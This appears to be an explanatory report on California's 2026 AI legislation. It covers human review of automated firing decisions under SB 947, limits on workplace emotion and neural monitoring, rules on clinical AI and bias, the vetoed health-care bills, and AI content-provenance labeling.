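SB 7 would have required employers to notify workers before using an automated decision system for employment decisions. It would also have barred employers from relying solely on such a system to discipline, fire or "deactivate" a worker (cut off a driver's or courier's access to the app they work through). The bill passed the Assembly 45 to 17 and the Senate 28 to 9, according to the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, its author.

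The governor gave three reasons in his veto message, which appears in the California State Senate's *Governor’s Vetoes* (2025):

- The notices would have applied to businesses using "even the most innocuous tools" without addressing actual misuse.
- Some restrictions were too broad. For example, employers could not have used customer ratings as a system's main data, even to reward good employees.
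- CalPrivacy was about to introduce its own rules on automated decisions, and he wanted to see how well they worked first.

The California Chamber of Commerce welcomed the veto and offered to work on "a thoughtful, targeted approach", according to CalChamber (2025).

SB 947 dealt with the first two objections. McNerney left out the advance notices, the notices to job applicants and the restriction on customer ratings, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947 (McNerney)* (2026). The final law even lets employers use online customer reviews to confirm a system's result.

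SB 947 did less to address Newsom's third objection. CalPrivacy's rules continue to apply alongside the bill, but Newsom signed it within a year of calling those rules "forthcoming", which left little time to assess them. The committee's comparison of the two bills quotes his first two objections but omits the third.

Lawmakers narrowed SB 947 again after the committee considered it in June:

| | Bill in June 2026 | Final law |
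|---|---|---|
| Who is protected | Employees and independent contractors | Employees |
| Human check | An independent investigation | Corroboration, which can use the system's own data |
| Predicting workers' behavior, beliefs or intentions for employment decisions | Banned | No general ban |
| What workers can ask for | A copy of up to 12 months of their data, the system's output and the name of its maker | A description of their data |

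Some summaries describe the older version. The WilmerHale review on Mondaq (2026), for instance, mentions a ban on "behavioral analyses" that the final law doesn't contain.

Removing contractors from the bill matters most for app-based work, and Uber and Lyft were among the bill's opponents in June. The law defines "employ" broadly, as "to engage, suffer, or permit to work", so a driver whom a company treats as a contractor could still claim to be an employee. But lawmakers deleted an explicit reference to contractors, which suggests they meant to exclude them.

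### What counts as an automated decision system?

The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) covers any computational process that meets three conditions:

- it comes from machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics or AI;
- it produces a simplified output, such as a score, classification or recommendation;
- employers use that output to assist or replace human judgment, with a material effect on people.

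The definition excludes spam filters, firewalls, antivirus software, account-access tools, calculators and databases, so a file that only stores each employee's sales is outside the law. A program that ranks employees by those figures could be covered even if it uses no AI, because data analytics is enough.

One product the committee described, WorkTime, monitors office workers' computer activity and ranks them by productivity and distraction. SB 947's human-review rules apply only to discipline and termination, so an employer could use WorkTime to help a struggling employee without having to follow them.

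The law binds private employers of any size, as well as state agencies, cities and school districts. It covers the University of California only if the university's regents agree. A union contract can waive the law if it does so explicitly and gives workers other protection from management by algorithm. The law also exempts some aircraft and defense work, where a federal law or contract requires the system or makes it reasonably necessary.

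### Sole and primary reliance

An employer may not rely "solely" on a system to discipline or terminate an employee. If it relies "primarily" on the system's output, it must direct a person to corroborate the decision. That person can use the data behind the output or other relevant information, such as:

- evaluations by supervisors or managers;
- personnel files;
- the employee's work;
- reviews by colleagues;
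- interviews with witnesses, which may include relevant online customer reviews.

If the employer can't corroborate the output, or the reviewer finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it for the decision.

SB 947 doesn't define "solely" or "primarily". It also doesn't require the reviewer to be independent of the manager who wants to fire the employee, or to have training in how the system works.

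When an employer has relied primarily on a system to make a decision, it must give the employee a separate written notice along with the decision. The notice must explain in plain language that the system was the main basis for the decision and that a person corroborated its output. It must also name a human contact and state that the employer can't retaliate against employees who use their rights.

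The employee can then ask for a "meaningful, objective description" of their own data that the system used. The law sets no deadline for the employer's answer and gives the employee no right to appeal the decision.

### An example: the slow warehouse worker

In a hypothetical warehouse, software counts the packages each employee scans against a target of 100 an hour. One employee averages 80 an hour over a 40-hour week, and the system recommends dismissal. The employer's duties depend on how much it relies on that recommendation.

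| Reliance on the system | What happens | Position under SB 947 |
|---|---|---|
| Sole | The system sends a dismissal letter, and no one reviews the case | Illegal |
| Primary | A manager dismisses the employee mainly because of the recommendation | Legal only if a person corroborates it and the employee gets the notice |
| Minor | A manager dismisses the employee for repeated absences and mentions the scanning rate as a further concern | No corroboration or notice required |

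A manager who clicks "approve" without looking at anything else has probably relied solely on the system too, because the manager has added no independent judgment.

In the second case, the reviewer might begin with the scanning records, which show that the employee scanned nothing for eight hours and 3,200 packages in the other 32, or 100 an hour. A supervisor then confirms that the conveyor belt broke down during those eight hours. The recommendation was misleading, so the warehouse can't use it to dismiss the employee.

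A reviewer who checked only the scanning records might never find this out. The records show the gap but not its cause, so the reviewer could decide that the employee had stopped working. SB 947 seems to allow this check because it lets the reviewer corroborate an output with the data that produced it. The supervisor's account would be much better evidence, but the law lists such sources only as options.

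If there had been no breakdown and the supervisor's evaluations also described slow work, the warehouse could dismiss the employee after giving the notice. SB 947 doesn't address whether 100 packages an hour is a reasonable target. California's separate rules on work quotas require their own notices, which SB 947's notice can't replace.

The third case could lead to a dispute over whether the scanning rate was a minor factor. The law favors the employee in such a dispute, because once the state shows that an employer used a system to make the decision, the employer must prove either that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules. A warehouse would therefore be wise to record its reasons, including the dates of the absences, before it dismisses anyone.

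That rule applies once the state has shown that a system contributed to a "disciplinary or deactivation decision". The phrase, which seems to be left over from an earlier draft, omits termination, so an employer might argue that the burden of proof doesn't shift in a dismissal case. A court would probably reject that argument, because the same sentence later mentions termination.

### Who enforces SB 947?

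The Labor Commissioner, who enforces California's employment laws, can investigate complaints, order temporary relief, issue citations and sue. Public prosecutors can also sue, but SB 947 doesn't give employees a right to sue.

The civil penalty is $500 per violation. If the warehouse dismissed 100 employees by software alone and a court counted one violation for each, the penalty would be $50,000, which a large employer could easily afford. The bigger risk is a lawsuit in which the state also seeks punitive damages, legal fees and a court order to stop using the system this way.

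### What SB 947 leaves alone

The rules on human review do not cover hiring, promotion, pay, work schedules or task assignments. They would not have applied to the hiring tool that Amazon abandoned in 2015 after finding that it excluded women. They also do not cover software such as Amadeus HotSOS, which tells hotel housekeepers which task to do next, unless the employer uses it to punish or fire them.

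The committee also described a company that put AI cameras in its delivery vans to assess drivers' safety. The system wrongly penalized drivers when other cars cut them off, and some lost bonuses as a result. How SB 947 applies to such a case could depend on what counts as "disciplinary". A driver could argue that losing a bonus for unsafe driving is discipline, while the company could call it an ordinary decision about pay.

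It is also unclear whether SB 947 covers layoffs, because it doesn't define "termination". But if a company uses software to rank its staff and dismisses the lowest tenth, the ranking is the main reason those particular people lost their jobs. The rules should therefore apply, even if the company had a good business reason to cut staff.

Three broader bans apply to any workplace use of an automated decision system. An employer may not use one to break employment, safety or civil rights laws, or to infer an employee's protected status, such as religion or disability. It also may not use one to "predict and take adverse action against" workers for exercising their legal rights.

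In June the committee described the last ban as covering an employer that predicts *or* punishes the use of legal rights. The final law uses "and" instead, so an employer that only makes the prediction could argue that it has not violated SB 947. The committee cited one product that makes such predictions, Perceptryx, which uses employee surveys and personnel data to estimate which groups or locations are likely to unionize.

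### AB 1883: emotions and neural data

AB 1883 bars employers from using AI surveillance tools on employees to recognize, infer or predict their emotional states or to collect their neural data. The enacted text in GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026) defines neural data as information obtained by measuring the activity of an employee's brain, spinal cord or other nerves.

A call center could not use AI to detect irritation in its agents' voices, and a factory could not make employees wear AI headbands that measure brain activity. The ban on reading emotions isn't limited to biometric data, so it should also cover software that scans employees' messages for anger. But estimating someone's alertness from their typing speed would not count as collecting neural data, because the definition excludes anything inferred from other kinds of information.

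An earlier version would also have restricted facial recognition to unlocking devices and secure areas and banned inferences from the way a person walks, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The final law contains neither rule, although *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments* still refers to "other specified forms of workplace monitoring". Employers may still use ordinary cameras and location trackers. The law protects only employees, so it probably doesn't stop a company from analyzing job applicants' emotions in video interviews.

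AB 1883's safety exception is harder to interpret, because the bill allows surveillance tools used "to ensure safety" without defining that phrase. A camera that warns a truck driver who is falling asleep is probably legal even without the exception, since tiredness isn't obviously an emotion. But a store might claim that it monitors employees for anger to prevent violence, and the exception, read literally, could allow that. A court might choose a narrower reading, because almost any employer could give a safety reason for watching its staff's moods. AB 1883 also has an exception for aircraft and defense work like the one in SB 947.

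The Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $500 per violation. The Senate Appropriations Committee removed employees' right to sue, according to the California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker*. But one clause in the final text still refers to an employee recovering a penalty, so lawyers may test whether some version of that right survived.

### AB 1331: surveillance in bathrooms

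AB 1331 prohibits employers from using surveillance tools to monitor employees in a workplace bathroom unless a court orders it. The ban covers cameras, microphones, location trackers and devices that record how employees spend their time, whether or not they use AI.

Employees may leave such devices behind when they go to the bathroom, unless state or federal law requires them to remain available during breaks. The enacted text in GovBuddy's *AB 1331* (2026) has several other exceptions:

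- An employee can choose to bring a device in.
- An employer can require a badge or personal alarm for identification, safety or access to a locked bathroom, provided it doesn't detect or record sound or video and has no built-in AI.
- An employer can check its tools for the "one-time entry and exit" of a bathroom.
- An employer can use tools that state or federal law requires, and some aircraft and defense work is exempt.

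AB 1331 now protects only bathrooms. The 2025 version would also have protected locker rooms, changing areas, break rooms, lactation spaces and cafeterias, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1331 (Elhawary)*. The bill leaves in place section 435 of the Labor Code, an older law that bars audio and video recording of employees in restrooms, locker rooms and changing rooms but doesn't cover location trackers.

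The earlier version also barred employers from collecting data on how often employees used these places. The final law omits that ban and allows the check on entry and exit, so an employer may still be able to time a bathroom visit. The law doesn't explain "one-time", but the term suggests that an employer can't keep a running record of every visit.

The same officials enforce AB 1331 as AB 1883, and the maximum penalty is again $500 per violation.

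### SB 951: notice of layoffs caused by AI

Newsom signed SB 951 on the same day, though it is not one of the 25 bills. California already requires employers to give 60 days' notice of a layoff of 50 or more people at a site with at least 75 employees, though the Los Angeles Times' *These new California laws test whether we still set the national agenda* presents this requirement as new. The notice must now disclose whether AI or other automation is a substantial cause of the layoff, according to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026). If so, it must also give the number, occupations and location of the affected jobs, the type of technology and the tasks it will take over. The state will publish quarterly summaries, which could become a useful record of AI's effect on employment but will miss smaller layoffs and jobs that companies stop filling. The state must separately report on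 AI and hiring by January 1, 2028.

### The unions' case and the employers' objections

The California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored SB 947, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation and TechEquity Action supported it. They wanted a person to be accountable for decisions that can take away someone's livelihood. In *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026), Sen. Jerry McNerney's office described the bill as the first such law in the nation.

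Supporters cited a 2025 survey by ResumeBuilder in which 60 percent of managers used AI to make important decisions about workers, such as raises and layoffs. Of those managers, 20 percent (12 percent of all managers surveyed) let AI make final decisions without human input. The figure suggests that fully automated decisions are not rare, but it doesn't show how many were dismissals or how many were wrong.

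The unions' other main example was Amazon. They said its warehouses had used algorithms to set quotas that led workers to skip bathroom breaks and safety measures. The complaint is serious, but SB 947 does little about workloads. An employer can still use software to set a demanding quota, as long as a person checks the evidence before anyone is disciplined for missing it.

CalChamber led a large coalition against SB 947 and objected to its "overly broad definitions or undefined standards", Mondaq reported. It told the Assembly committee that the bill covered low-risk software and businesses of every size, and that any misstep could lead to expensive litigation. It also warned that the bill could discourage people from developing tools that reduce bias in decisions.

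The complaint about undefined standards is stronger than the complaint about broad definitions. The definition of an automated decision system is broad, but it copies one that California already uses for an inventory of state agencies' software, and the main duties apply only when an employer disciplines or fires someone. A small shop that uses software to plan shifts has almost nothing to do. But every employer that uses a score in a dismissal has to guess whether it has relied "primarily" on that score. The safest course is to treat any significant use of a score as primary reliance, which means doing a review and giving a short notice.

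The fear of litigation was more reasonable for bills that let workers sue. Only public officials can bring cases under SB 947, so a small employer is unlikely to face mass demand letters like those businesses received over website tracking. Public employers had the same concerns as private ones, and the state associations of cities and counties both opposed the bill in June.

### How do these laws fit with the 2025 rules?

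California adopted two sets of rules on automated decisions in 2025, before Newsom vetoed SB 7. CalPrivacy's rules under the CCPA apply to "significant" decisions, which include decisions about jobs, contract work and pay. According to MultiState's *California’s Newsom Signs 8 AI Bills and Vetoes 3 Others* (2025), a business must notify people that it uses automated technology for such decisions. People also have rights to opt out and to have a person review the result. (The article mistakenly lists SB 7 among the bills that Newsom signed.)

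Since October 2025, rules written by the state's Civil Rights Council have prohibited employers from using automated systems to discriminate against employees or applicants. The rules can apply even if the employer didn't intend to discriminate, such as when a hiring tool rejects a disproportionate number of women. They also cover companies that sell these systems to employers.

SB 947 adds a check on individual mistakes. A warehouse's system might treat every group of employees equally and still recommend firing someone because a conveyor belt broke. Discrimination rules would do little to help that person, but SB 947 requires someone to look at the evidence.

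An employer that gives SB 947's notice doesn't have to give a substantially similar one under another state law. This exemption doesn't excuse a business from CalPrivacy's rules, so a large company may have to follow two procedures for the same dismissal. A city government or a company too small for the CCPA has to follow only SB 947's procedure.

Job applicants and contractors depend on the older rules. An applicant rejected by software can't use SB 947, but may have rights under CalPrivacy's rules if the company is large enough. The applicant can also complain of discrimination under the Civil Rights Council's rules. A driver who loses access to an app may also be able to use CalPrivacy's rules, since Newsom's 2025 veto message described them as covering independent contractors. If the company is too small to be covered by the CCPA, neither CalPrivacy's rules nor SB 947 would guarantee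 the driver a human review.

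## What may AI do in health care?

From January 1, 2027, hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices in California may use AI to help licensed professionals, but not to do their clinical work independently (AB 1979). SB 503 takes effect the same day and requires developers and users of clinical software to look for biased effects and reduce them. Newsom signed both bills on September 30, 2026. That day he also vetoed AB 2575, which would have protected health workers who overrule clinical software, and SB 903, which would have limited AI in psychotherapy.

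### What AB 1979 requires

AB 1979 covers four kinds of places, according to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1979*. The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) explains what each term means:

- health facilities, such as hospitals, which admit people for 24 hours or longer;
- clinics, which treat people for less than 24 hours;
- the office of a doctor who practices alone;
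- the offices of a group practice of two or more doctors.

The list does not include pharmacies, therapists' private offices or companies that offer AI directly to patients. It also leaves out health insurers, but an earlier California law, SB 1120, bars health plans from using AI to make clinical decisions without a clinician, according to National Law Review's *AI in Psychotherapy*.

These places must follow two main rules. They may not use AI to "independently perform" a clinical function that the law reserves for licensed professionals. They must also take reasonable steps to ensure that a professional "retains the ability to exercise independent professional judgment" when a clinical decision-support system informs a patient's care. The final definition of such a system, quoted in Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026), covers AI that produces a prediction, recommendation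 or similar output to help with decisions about diagnosis, treatment or the timing of care.

Neither rule applies to paperwork and messages that involve no professional judgment, such as appointment reminders.

Sources disagree about a third rule. Holland & Knight and GovBuddy's *AB 1979* list a ban on using AI to direct unlicensed staff in licensed work, which would stop a clinic from having an app talk an untrained aide through a nurse's assessment. The official digest mentions only the ban on independent work. (GovBuddy's summary also credits AB 1979 with a disclaimer rule for AI-written messages to patients, but that rule comes from a 2024 law, AB 3030.)

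### What does "independently" mean?

AB 1979 relies on other laws to determine which tasks need a license. In medicine, only a licensed human may diagnose and treat patients, according to the Medical Board of California. Prescribing a drug requires an appropriate prior examination and a medical reason for the drug. A doctor doesn't have to see the patient in person or talk to them live if remote care meets professional standards. Doctors may also use AI as a tool.

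It was therefore already illegal for software to practice medicine. AB 1979 adds a duty for the hospital or clinic that installs the software. This duty covers nursing and other licensed professions as well as medicine.

Neither the official digest nor the July version of the bill defines "independently". The most natural reading is that AI works independently if its decision takes effect before a licensed person has made that decision themselves. The table applies this reading to three uses of AI in a clinic or hospital.

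| Use | Probably legal | Probably illegal |
|---|---|---|
| Triage by chatbot | The chatbot collects symptoms, and a nurse decides how urgently the patient needs care | The chatbot tells a patient with chest pain to stay home, and no licensed person reviews the case |
| Reading an X-ray | Software marks a possible fracture, and a doctor examines the image and signs the report | The hospital gives the patient the software's diagnosis without a doctor's review |
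| Renewing a prescription | Software checks the patient's record and prepares a renewal for a doctor to approve | Software issues a new prescription by itself |

Triage is harder to classify when a chatbot only decides the order in which nurses call patients back. A nurse will speak to everyone, but a seriously ill patient at the bottom of the list could wait for hours. Since the law covers software that helps decide the timing of care, the clinic should at least let nurses change the order. The National Union of Healthcare Workers has already filed a complaint with state regulators over Kaiser Permanente's alleged use of an algorithm in mental health triage, according to the Los Angeles Times' *As AI ‘therapists’ dish out advice, California lawmakers try to set some* (2026).

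A doctor's signature on an X-ray report doesn't prove that the doctor looked at the image. If a hospital expected a doctor to sign 300 reports an hour, the doctor would have 12 seconds for each. AB 1979 sets no minimum time for a review, so a regulator who objected would have to argue that the hospital had not taken reasonable steps to preserve the doctor's judgment, or that the software was in practice working independently.

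Software can probably release a refill that a doctor has already authorized, because that involves no new medical decision. Renewing an expired prescription requires one, since the patient's health may have changed. A clinic might have a doctor set criteria in advance, such as stable blood pressure and a recent kidney test, and let software renew the drug for everyone who meets them. The clinic could argue that the doctor made the decision by setting the criteria, but a regulator could reply that no licensed professional had considered whether the drug still suited the patient. The regulator seems to have the better argument, because the law on prescribing requires an examination and a medical reason for each patient.

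### Who enforces AB 1979?

The Medical Board of California and its counterpart for osteopathic doctors can discipline doctors who break the law. If a violation amounts to practicing a health profession without a license, the licensing board for that profession can also ask a court to stop it.

It is less clear who would act against a hospital for a lesser violation, such as pressuring nurses to follow software. An earlier draft would have counted every violation as unfair competition, allowing lawsuits under the state's Unfair Competition Law. On July 2, lawmakers replaced that clause with enforcement under the licensing laws for hospitals and clinics, according to the text in the California State Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026). The official digest of the final law mentions neither approach.

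Cost may also limit enforcement. The Medical Board of California expected the July version of the bill to bring generally minor costs, but possibly major ones if the board had to seek a court order.

### Privacy rules for health chatbots

AB 1979 also extends California's medical privacy law, the Confidentiality of Medical Information Act, to some chatbots that companies offer directly to consumers. The act applies if the company markets the chatbot as supporting health services and the chatbot uses people's health information for that purpose. The company then has the same duty of confidentiality as a health provider. It generally can't sell medical information or use it for marketing without the person's authorization.

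According to the California State Board of Behavioral Sciences, the bill's author said that ChatGPT and Copilot were offering to connect to people's medical records. The marketing requirement leaves it unclear whether the law protects someone who describes symptoms to a general assistant. A company that advertises a health feature would struggle to deny that the law covers it, but could argue that an ordinary conversation about a headache isn't covered.

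### How AB 1979 changed

Assembly Member Mia Bonta wrote the bill, and the California Nurses Association sponsored it. An early version would have stopped health care organizations from using AI for activities that require a licensed professional's clinical judgment, according to the union's fact sheet, *A.B. 1979* (2026). The National Union of Healthcare Workers and the Board of Behavioral Sciences, which licenses many of the state's therapists, also supported the bill. The Medical Board was neutral.

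In *AB 1979 (Bonta)*, Farouk (2026) urged Assembly members, on behalf of the California Hospital Association, to vote no unless lawmakers amended the bill. He argued that some software assists clinicians, for example by detecting cancer early or warning staff that a patient is getting worse. Other opponents complained that the bill didn't distinguish between AI that informs a decision and AI that replaces the person making it.

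Some doctors had similar concerns. America's Physician Groups and the California Radiological Society, whose members read X-rays and other scans, opposed the bill unless it was amended, as did Kaiser Permanente. TechNet and Epic, a medical records company, opposed it outright.

The July amendments largely addressed the complaint about replacing clinicians. Lawmakers added the ban on AI working independently and dropped a rule that no clinical decision could be based solely on an AI system's output. That rule would have applied more directly to the doctor who signs an X-ray report without looking, but it would have required hospitals to prove what each doctor had considered. The California Hospital Association was neutral on the final bill.

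### What SB 503 requires

SB 503 applies to developers of clinical decision-support systems and to "deployers", which include the health care providers that use them. Both must make reasonable efforts to identify systems with a known or reasonably foreseeable risk of "biased impacts", which Holland & Knight summarizes as worse access to care, quality of care or health outcomes because of a protected characteristic such as race, sex or age.

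Finding a risk creates further duties:

- **Both** must take reasonable steps to reduce the risk.
- **Developers** must tell deployers what the system is for and what risks they can foresee. They must also supply documents on the data they used to train it, how well those data represent different groups, how they tested for bias, and how to use and monitor the system.
- **Deployers** must monitor the system's effects and act on problems that they find or could reasonably foresee.

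Suppose a clinic buys a program that looks for skin cancer in photographs. The developer's documents show that most of the training photographs were of light skin, so the clinic can foresee that the program may miss more cancers on dark skin. The clinic might have a dermatologist review every photograph of a patient with dark skin while it checks the program's results. If the program then misses 5 percent of cancers on light skin and 15 percent on dark skin, the clinic will need to do more, such as ask the developer to retrain the program or stop using it for patients with dark skin.

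The law doesn't set an acceptable error rate or a maximum difference between groups. What counts as "reasonable" will probably depend on the provider's size and how much harm an error could cause. A small clinic may never treat enough patients from a particular group to detect a difference, so the developer's testing is especially important.

SB 503 was less controversial than AB 1979 at first. An early version passed the Senate 38 to 0, according to the Assembly Committee on Health's *SB 503 (Weber Pierson)* (2025), and the hospital association supported it in July 2025. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection then added a requirement for independent audits, which would have begun in 2030.

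The hospital association asked lawmakers to fix the audit rules. In a letter for the association, Farouk objected that there were no accepted standards for auditors' skills or for measuring AI's performance. He also said it was unclear whether auditors would judge a hospital's efforts or the software. ATA Action (2025), a telehealth group, supported the bill's aim but opposed that version because of the audits.

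Holland & Knight's account of the final law mentions no audit requirement. The objections about standards were reasonable, but without an audit, patients and regulators have to rely mainly on companies and hospitals to look for their own mistakes. WilmerHale found no new right for patients to sue under SB 503.

### A program that mistook cost for need

The fact sheet *SB 503*, from the office of the bill's author, Senator Akilah Weber Pierson, cites one of the best-known cases of bias in health care software. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied a program that helped hospitals choose patients for extra care in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019). The program scored patients by predicting how much their treatment would cost.

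The program did not use race as an input, but cost was a poor measure of need. The health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. Correcting this would have raised the Black share of patients chosen for extra help from 17.7 percent to 46.5 percent. The researchers then worked with the developer on a version that predicted illness as well as cost, which reduced the bias by 84 percent.

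This case supports SB 503's approach because the developer could fix much of the problem once someone looked for it. But the final law might not cover the same program. The 2025 version explicitly covered AI for "health care resource allocation", while the final definition mentions only diagnosis, treatment and the timing of care. A patient could argue that choosing people for extra care is a decision about treatment. A hospital could respond that it was only allocating limited places, and that lawmakers had removed the words that covered allocation.

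A 2023 study that Bonta cited suggests that a human reviewer may not catch biased advice from AI. When clinicians diagnosed patients with help from a carefully designed AI system, their accuracy improved slightly for certain disorders. With a systematically biased system, accuracy fell from 73 percent to 62 percent. The clinicians were free to reject the advice, which is the same protection that AB 1979 relies on.

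### AB 2575: health workers who overrule the software

AB 2575 would have dealt with two reasons a nurse or doctor might hesitate to reject an AI system's advice, or might be blamed for following it.

1. **Retaliation.** An employer could not have punished a worker who provides patient care based solely on the worker's decision to follow or override a system's output. The worker could have complained to the Labor Commissioner.
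2. **Liability.** A company or hospital that developed, selected or deployed the system could not have escaped liability by arguing that a health worker should have overridden it.

The second rule concerned superseding cause, a legal defense that a later event ended an earlier party's responsibility for harm. Suppose software finds no sign of a dangerous infection in a patient, a nurse accepts the result, and the patient dies. Under AB 2575, the developer could not have escaped liability by claiming that the nurse's failure to override the software was a superseding cause. The June text, in LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2026), would still have let the developer argue that the nurse shared the blame.

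The June version would also have required hospitals and clinics to give staff, on request, a list of the systems they used and information about each system's purpose, risks and training data. Lawmakers removed these duties before the final vote, according to the bill's digest on CalMatters.

A coalition of doctors, hospitals, health plans and life sciences companies opposed the bill. In a letter to senators, the California Hospital Association said the bill would give workers "unrestrained authority" to override a system without review, which could harm patients. It also said hospitals would be unable to act against a worker even if a patient was harmed.

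This seems to overstate the bill's effect. The June text preserved workers' duty to meet professional standards and banned only punishment "based solely" on following or overriding the system, so a hospital could still have disciplined a nurse for careless treatment.

According to Holland & Knight, Newsom vetoed the bill because he considered the "solely" standard impractical to prove and thought the Labor Commissioner lacked the medical expertise to judge standards of care. The first objection is persuasive because an employer can usually find another reason to punish someone, so the rule might have protected few workers. The second is also reasonable, although the Commissioner could have consulted medical experts. Neither objection applies to the liability rule, which courts would have handled.

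The signed laws replace only part of what AB 2575 offered:

- A hospital that fires nurses for overriding software may violate AB 1979, because its staff no longer have a real ability to use their own judgment. But AB 1979 gives a fired nurse no new complaint to the Labor Commissioner.
- If a hospital uses software to count overrides and recommend discipline, SB 947 may require a person to check the recommendation from July 2027.
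- An existing law prevents defendants from claiming that AI caused harm autonomously. It doesn't stop them from arguing that a nurse should have overridden the AI.
- SB 503 requires developers to give deployers much of the information in the June version of AB 2575. It doesn't clearly entitle an individual nurse to see it.

### SB 903: AI in psychotherapy

SB 903 would have let therapists use AI for administrative and supporting work but not as a substitute for a therapist. Senator Steve Padilla wrote the bill partly in response to the growing use of chatbots for mental health advice. The Los Angeles Times reported that, by some estimates, one in eight teenagers and young adults uses them this way. It also described a chatbot character called "Psychologist" that claimed expertise in empathy, with a disclaimer in smaller type that it wasn't a real person.

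The National Union of Healthcare Workers and associations of psychologists, therapists and counselors supported SB 903. Le Ondra Clark Harvey of the California Behavioral Health Association told lawmakers that chatbots could give inaccurate information or mishandle a crisis. Supporters also wanted to keep therapists from losing work to AI.

TechNet objected mainly to the limits on clinics. Its California director, Robert Boykin, said the bill would put "a clinician bottleneck" in front of screening tools that help people get care sooner. Nearly a third of Californians do live in areas with too few mental health providers, according to *California Legislature Moves to Ban Dangerous AI Therapy Bots*, from Senator Steve Padilla's office. But Padilla's office cited this shortage to explain why people turn to chatbots that may not be safe.

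In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill would restrict which tools clinicians could use and make them directly approve even "routine screening determinations", the National Law Review reports. He also thought its definitions were broad enough to harm clinical tools not intended to replace therapy.

The objection makes sense for a tool like a depression questionnaire. If software adds up a patient's answers and suggests an appointment within a week, requiring a therapist's approval may do little except delay the appointment. But screening can also miss someone in danger, so the bill could have required approval only when the software recommended less urgent care.

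The governor's objection is a much weaker reason to reject the bill's rules on chatbots that offer therapy directly to the public, because those products do replace a therapist. Newsom couldn't sign only that part, so both parts failed.

| What SB 903 would have required | What the law provides without it |
|---|---|
| No therapeutic conversations by AI unless the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared the product | AB 1979 bars hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices from using AI as an independent therapist, but not companies that offer chatbots to the public |
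| No marketing of a chatbot's services as therapy or calling it a "therapist" | A 2025 law, AB 489, bars AI products from implying that they have a health care license |
| A patient's informed consent before AI records, transcribes or screens them | CIPA generally requires consent to record a confidential conversation, but not specific consent to AI screening |
| A licensed professional's approval of AI diagnoses, treatment plans, emotion detection and triage | AB 1979 covers work that needs a license, but not in a therapist's private office |

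Adults who use chatbots on their own lose the most from the veto. Starting in July 2027, SB 1119 will give children some protection by requiring companies to take reasonable measures to stop companion chatbots from trying to diagnose or treat them.

Other states have chosen different rules, according to the National Law Review. Nevada bans AI mental health chatbots and generally limits therapists to using AI for administrative work. Utah allows the chatbots if they disclose that they are AI. SB 903's rules for therapists were closest to those of Colorado and Maine, which let AI recommend treatment if a clinician reviews and approves it. Experience in those two states could show whether requiring approval slows care as much as TechNet and Newsom feared.

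SB 903 passed the Assembly 74 to 1 and won final Senate approval 40 to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA SB903*. Both votes exceeded the two-thirds majority needed to override a veto, but LegiScan lists no override vote. Padilla plans to reintroduce the bill in the session that begins on December 7, 2026. A version that did not regulate routine screening and focused on chatbots for the public would meet Newsom's main objection, but his successor would decide whether to sign it.

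## When must people be told that AI made what they see?

California requires AI companies to put hidden labels in the images, video and audio their systems make. From January 1, 2027, large online platforms must show people what standard labels contain. SB 1000 extends the hidden-label rule to companies of any size, and AB 2713 revises the platforms' duties. People who make an AI picture generally don't have to label it visibly, but SB 1050 requires advertisers to disclose a realistic AI performer featured prominently in an ad. SB 1111 confirms that people can sue a company that uses an AI copy of their face or voice without their consent to sell something.

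Newsom signed SB 1050 on September 16, 2026, and the other three bills on September 30.

### The AI Transparency Act before SB 1000

Senator Josh Becker wrote the California AI Transparency Act, which the legislature passed in 2024 as SB 942. It applied to companies whose generative AI systems were open to the public in California and had more than one million monthly visitors or users. Each company had to:

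- put a hidden label, or "latent disclosure", in images, video and audio, giving the company's name, the system and its version, the time and date, and a unique identifier;
- offer users the option of a visible label, or "manifest disclosure";
- provide a free public tool for checking whether its own system had made or altered a file.

The labels don't apply to text, so a reader of an AI-written article gets no notice under this law. Separate rules cover chatbots that people might mistake for humans.

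A 2025 amendment, AB 853, delayed the start from January to August 2, 2026 and added duties for other businesses. Large platforms must display provenance data starting in 2027. The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* requires new cameras, phones and voice recorders from 2028 to let users add a hidden label to what they record. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000* (2026) summarizes the plan as labeling AI content "fake", labeling much real content "real", and displaying both labels online.

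Only public lawyers can enforce the Act, as Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) points out.

### How a picture gets its record, and loses it

The main technical standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. Its record is called a manifest, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes its parts. An AI image generator attaches one roughly like this:

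1. **Record.** The generator writes down where the image came from, any edits and whether AI was involved.
2. **Binding.** It calculates a code from the image and adds this to the record. Changing the image would change the code.
3. **Signature.** The company signs the record with a secret digital key, and a certificate identifies the company.
4. **Check.** Another program recalculates the code and tests the signature. If either fails, someone has changed the image or the record.

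A valid manifest shows a file's history, but *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) stresses that this doesn't prove the content is true. For example, a genuine photograph of a flood can have a false caption.

The manifest is also easy to lose because it is separate from the visible picture. A screenshot copies what is on the screen into a new file without the manifest. Many platforms compress uploaded images and save them again, and the new file may not include the manifest. A missing manifest therefore doesn't show whether AI made a picture, which could be an old photograph or a copy of an AI image.

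An invisible watermark lasts longer because it is made of small changes to the picture itself. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google has put its SynthID watermark on more than ten billion images and video frames. A survey, *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), reports that SynthID survives common edits more than 99 percent of the time.

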